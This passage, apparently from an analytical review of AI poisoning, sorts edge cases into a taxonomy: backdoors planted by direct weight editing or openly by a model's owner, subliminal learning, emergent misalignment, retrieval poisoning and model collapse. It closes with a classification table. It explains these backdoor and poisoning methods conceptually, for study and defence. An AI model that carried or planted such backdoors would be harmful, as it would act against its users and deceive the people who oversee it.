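An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing a model's weights without any training, as Microsoft's researchers did with Lazarus. Fendley and colleagues seem to exclude this, because their criteria mention changing weights through pretraining or fine-tuning. But they also include methods that change a subset of the weights, and they cite BadEdit, a model-editing attack, as one that further fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove.

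Direct editing of weights belongs under model poisoning, with "after training" as its stage and no poison rate. A strict definition of poisoning as interference with training would exclude it, but then two files could contain the same backdoored weights and only the one produced by training would count as poisoned. A company that downloads either file faces the same risk and can't tell how it was made. Gu and colleagues already allowed their dishonest trainer to write weights by hand in 2017.

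The opposite problem arises when a model's owner plants the backdoor. Fendley and colleagues describe work by Hintersdorf and colleagues, who altered a text encoder to treat personal names such as "Joe Biden" as neutral terms such as "a person", which protects people's privacy. Another group made image generators produce a fixed picture whenever a request contained a banned word. The technique is the same as in an attack, and the trigger and behaviour fit the scheme. But if the owner does this openly, there's no victim, so the backdoor isn't an attack.

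### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual decline of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu describe the training data at each round *t* as a mixture:

$$\mathcal D_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal D_0+\lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

Here $\mathcal D_0$ is human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the output of the current model, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the mixture that comes from the model. Common patterns become more common with each round, and rare ones gradually disappear.

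Suppose a rare dialect makes up 1% of human text and each model produces it half as often as it appears in the training data. If every new model trains only on the previous one's output, the dialect's share halves each time and is below 0.001% after ten rounds. If half of each model's training data is human text, the dialect's share of the output settles at about 0.33%. Researchers disagree about how much generated text is safe to train on. Xie and Hu cite some findings that even a small proportion can cause collapse and others that it does no lasting harm below certain limits.

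Model collapse is not normally poisoning, because, as Xie and Hu point out, it usually comes from accumulated errors and not from anyone's plan. The entries for goal, control and knowledge would all be blank. Someone who deliberately flooded the web with generated text to ruin future models would be poisoning them, even if the damage happened in the same way. Collapse can still look like an availability attack, since bad training data makes the model worse for everyone. Some defences also overlap, since a developer who filters out machine-generated text might also remove poisoned documents that a model wrote.

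Defining a poisoning attack by intent is awkward because a developer who finds strange behaviour in a model may never learn whether anyone planned it. Many repairs, such as retraining on better data, could help either way. But intent matters when deciding what to do next, because an attacker who has failed once may adapt and try again.

| Case | What changes the model's behaviour | What makes it hard to classify | Verdict |
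|---|---|---|---|
| Agent backdoor, rare string | New pretraining documents | The command is fixed but the harm isn't | Data poisoning |
| Agent backdoor, ordinary string | New pretraining documents | The user supplies the trigger | Data poisoning |
| Subliminal learning | Another model's harmless-looking output | The examples show no trace of the trait | Data poisoning only if someone passes the trait on deliberately |
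| Emergent misalignment | Narrow fine-tuning data | The effect is much broader than the data | Data poisoning only if someone plants the data to change the model |
| Deletion | Missing training examples | The poison rate is zero | Data poisoning, unless the developer chose to delete them |
| Associative poisoning | Altered combinations of features | No single output is a success | Data poisoning, measured over many outputs |
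| Chatbot that learns from users | Conversations that later become training data | The attacker is an ordinary user | Data poisoning once the company trains on them |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents the model looks up | The weights stay the same | A separate type of attack |
| Direct weight editing | The weights themselves | Nobody trains anything | Model poisoning |
| Backdoor planted openly by the owner | Training or weights | There is no victim | A backdoor but not an attack |
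| Model collapse | Repeated training on generated data | There is no attacker | Not poisoning, unless someone causes it deliberately |
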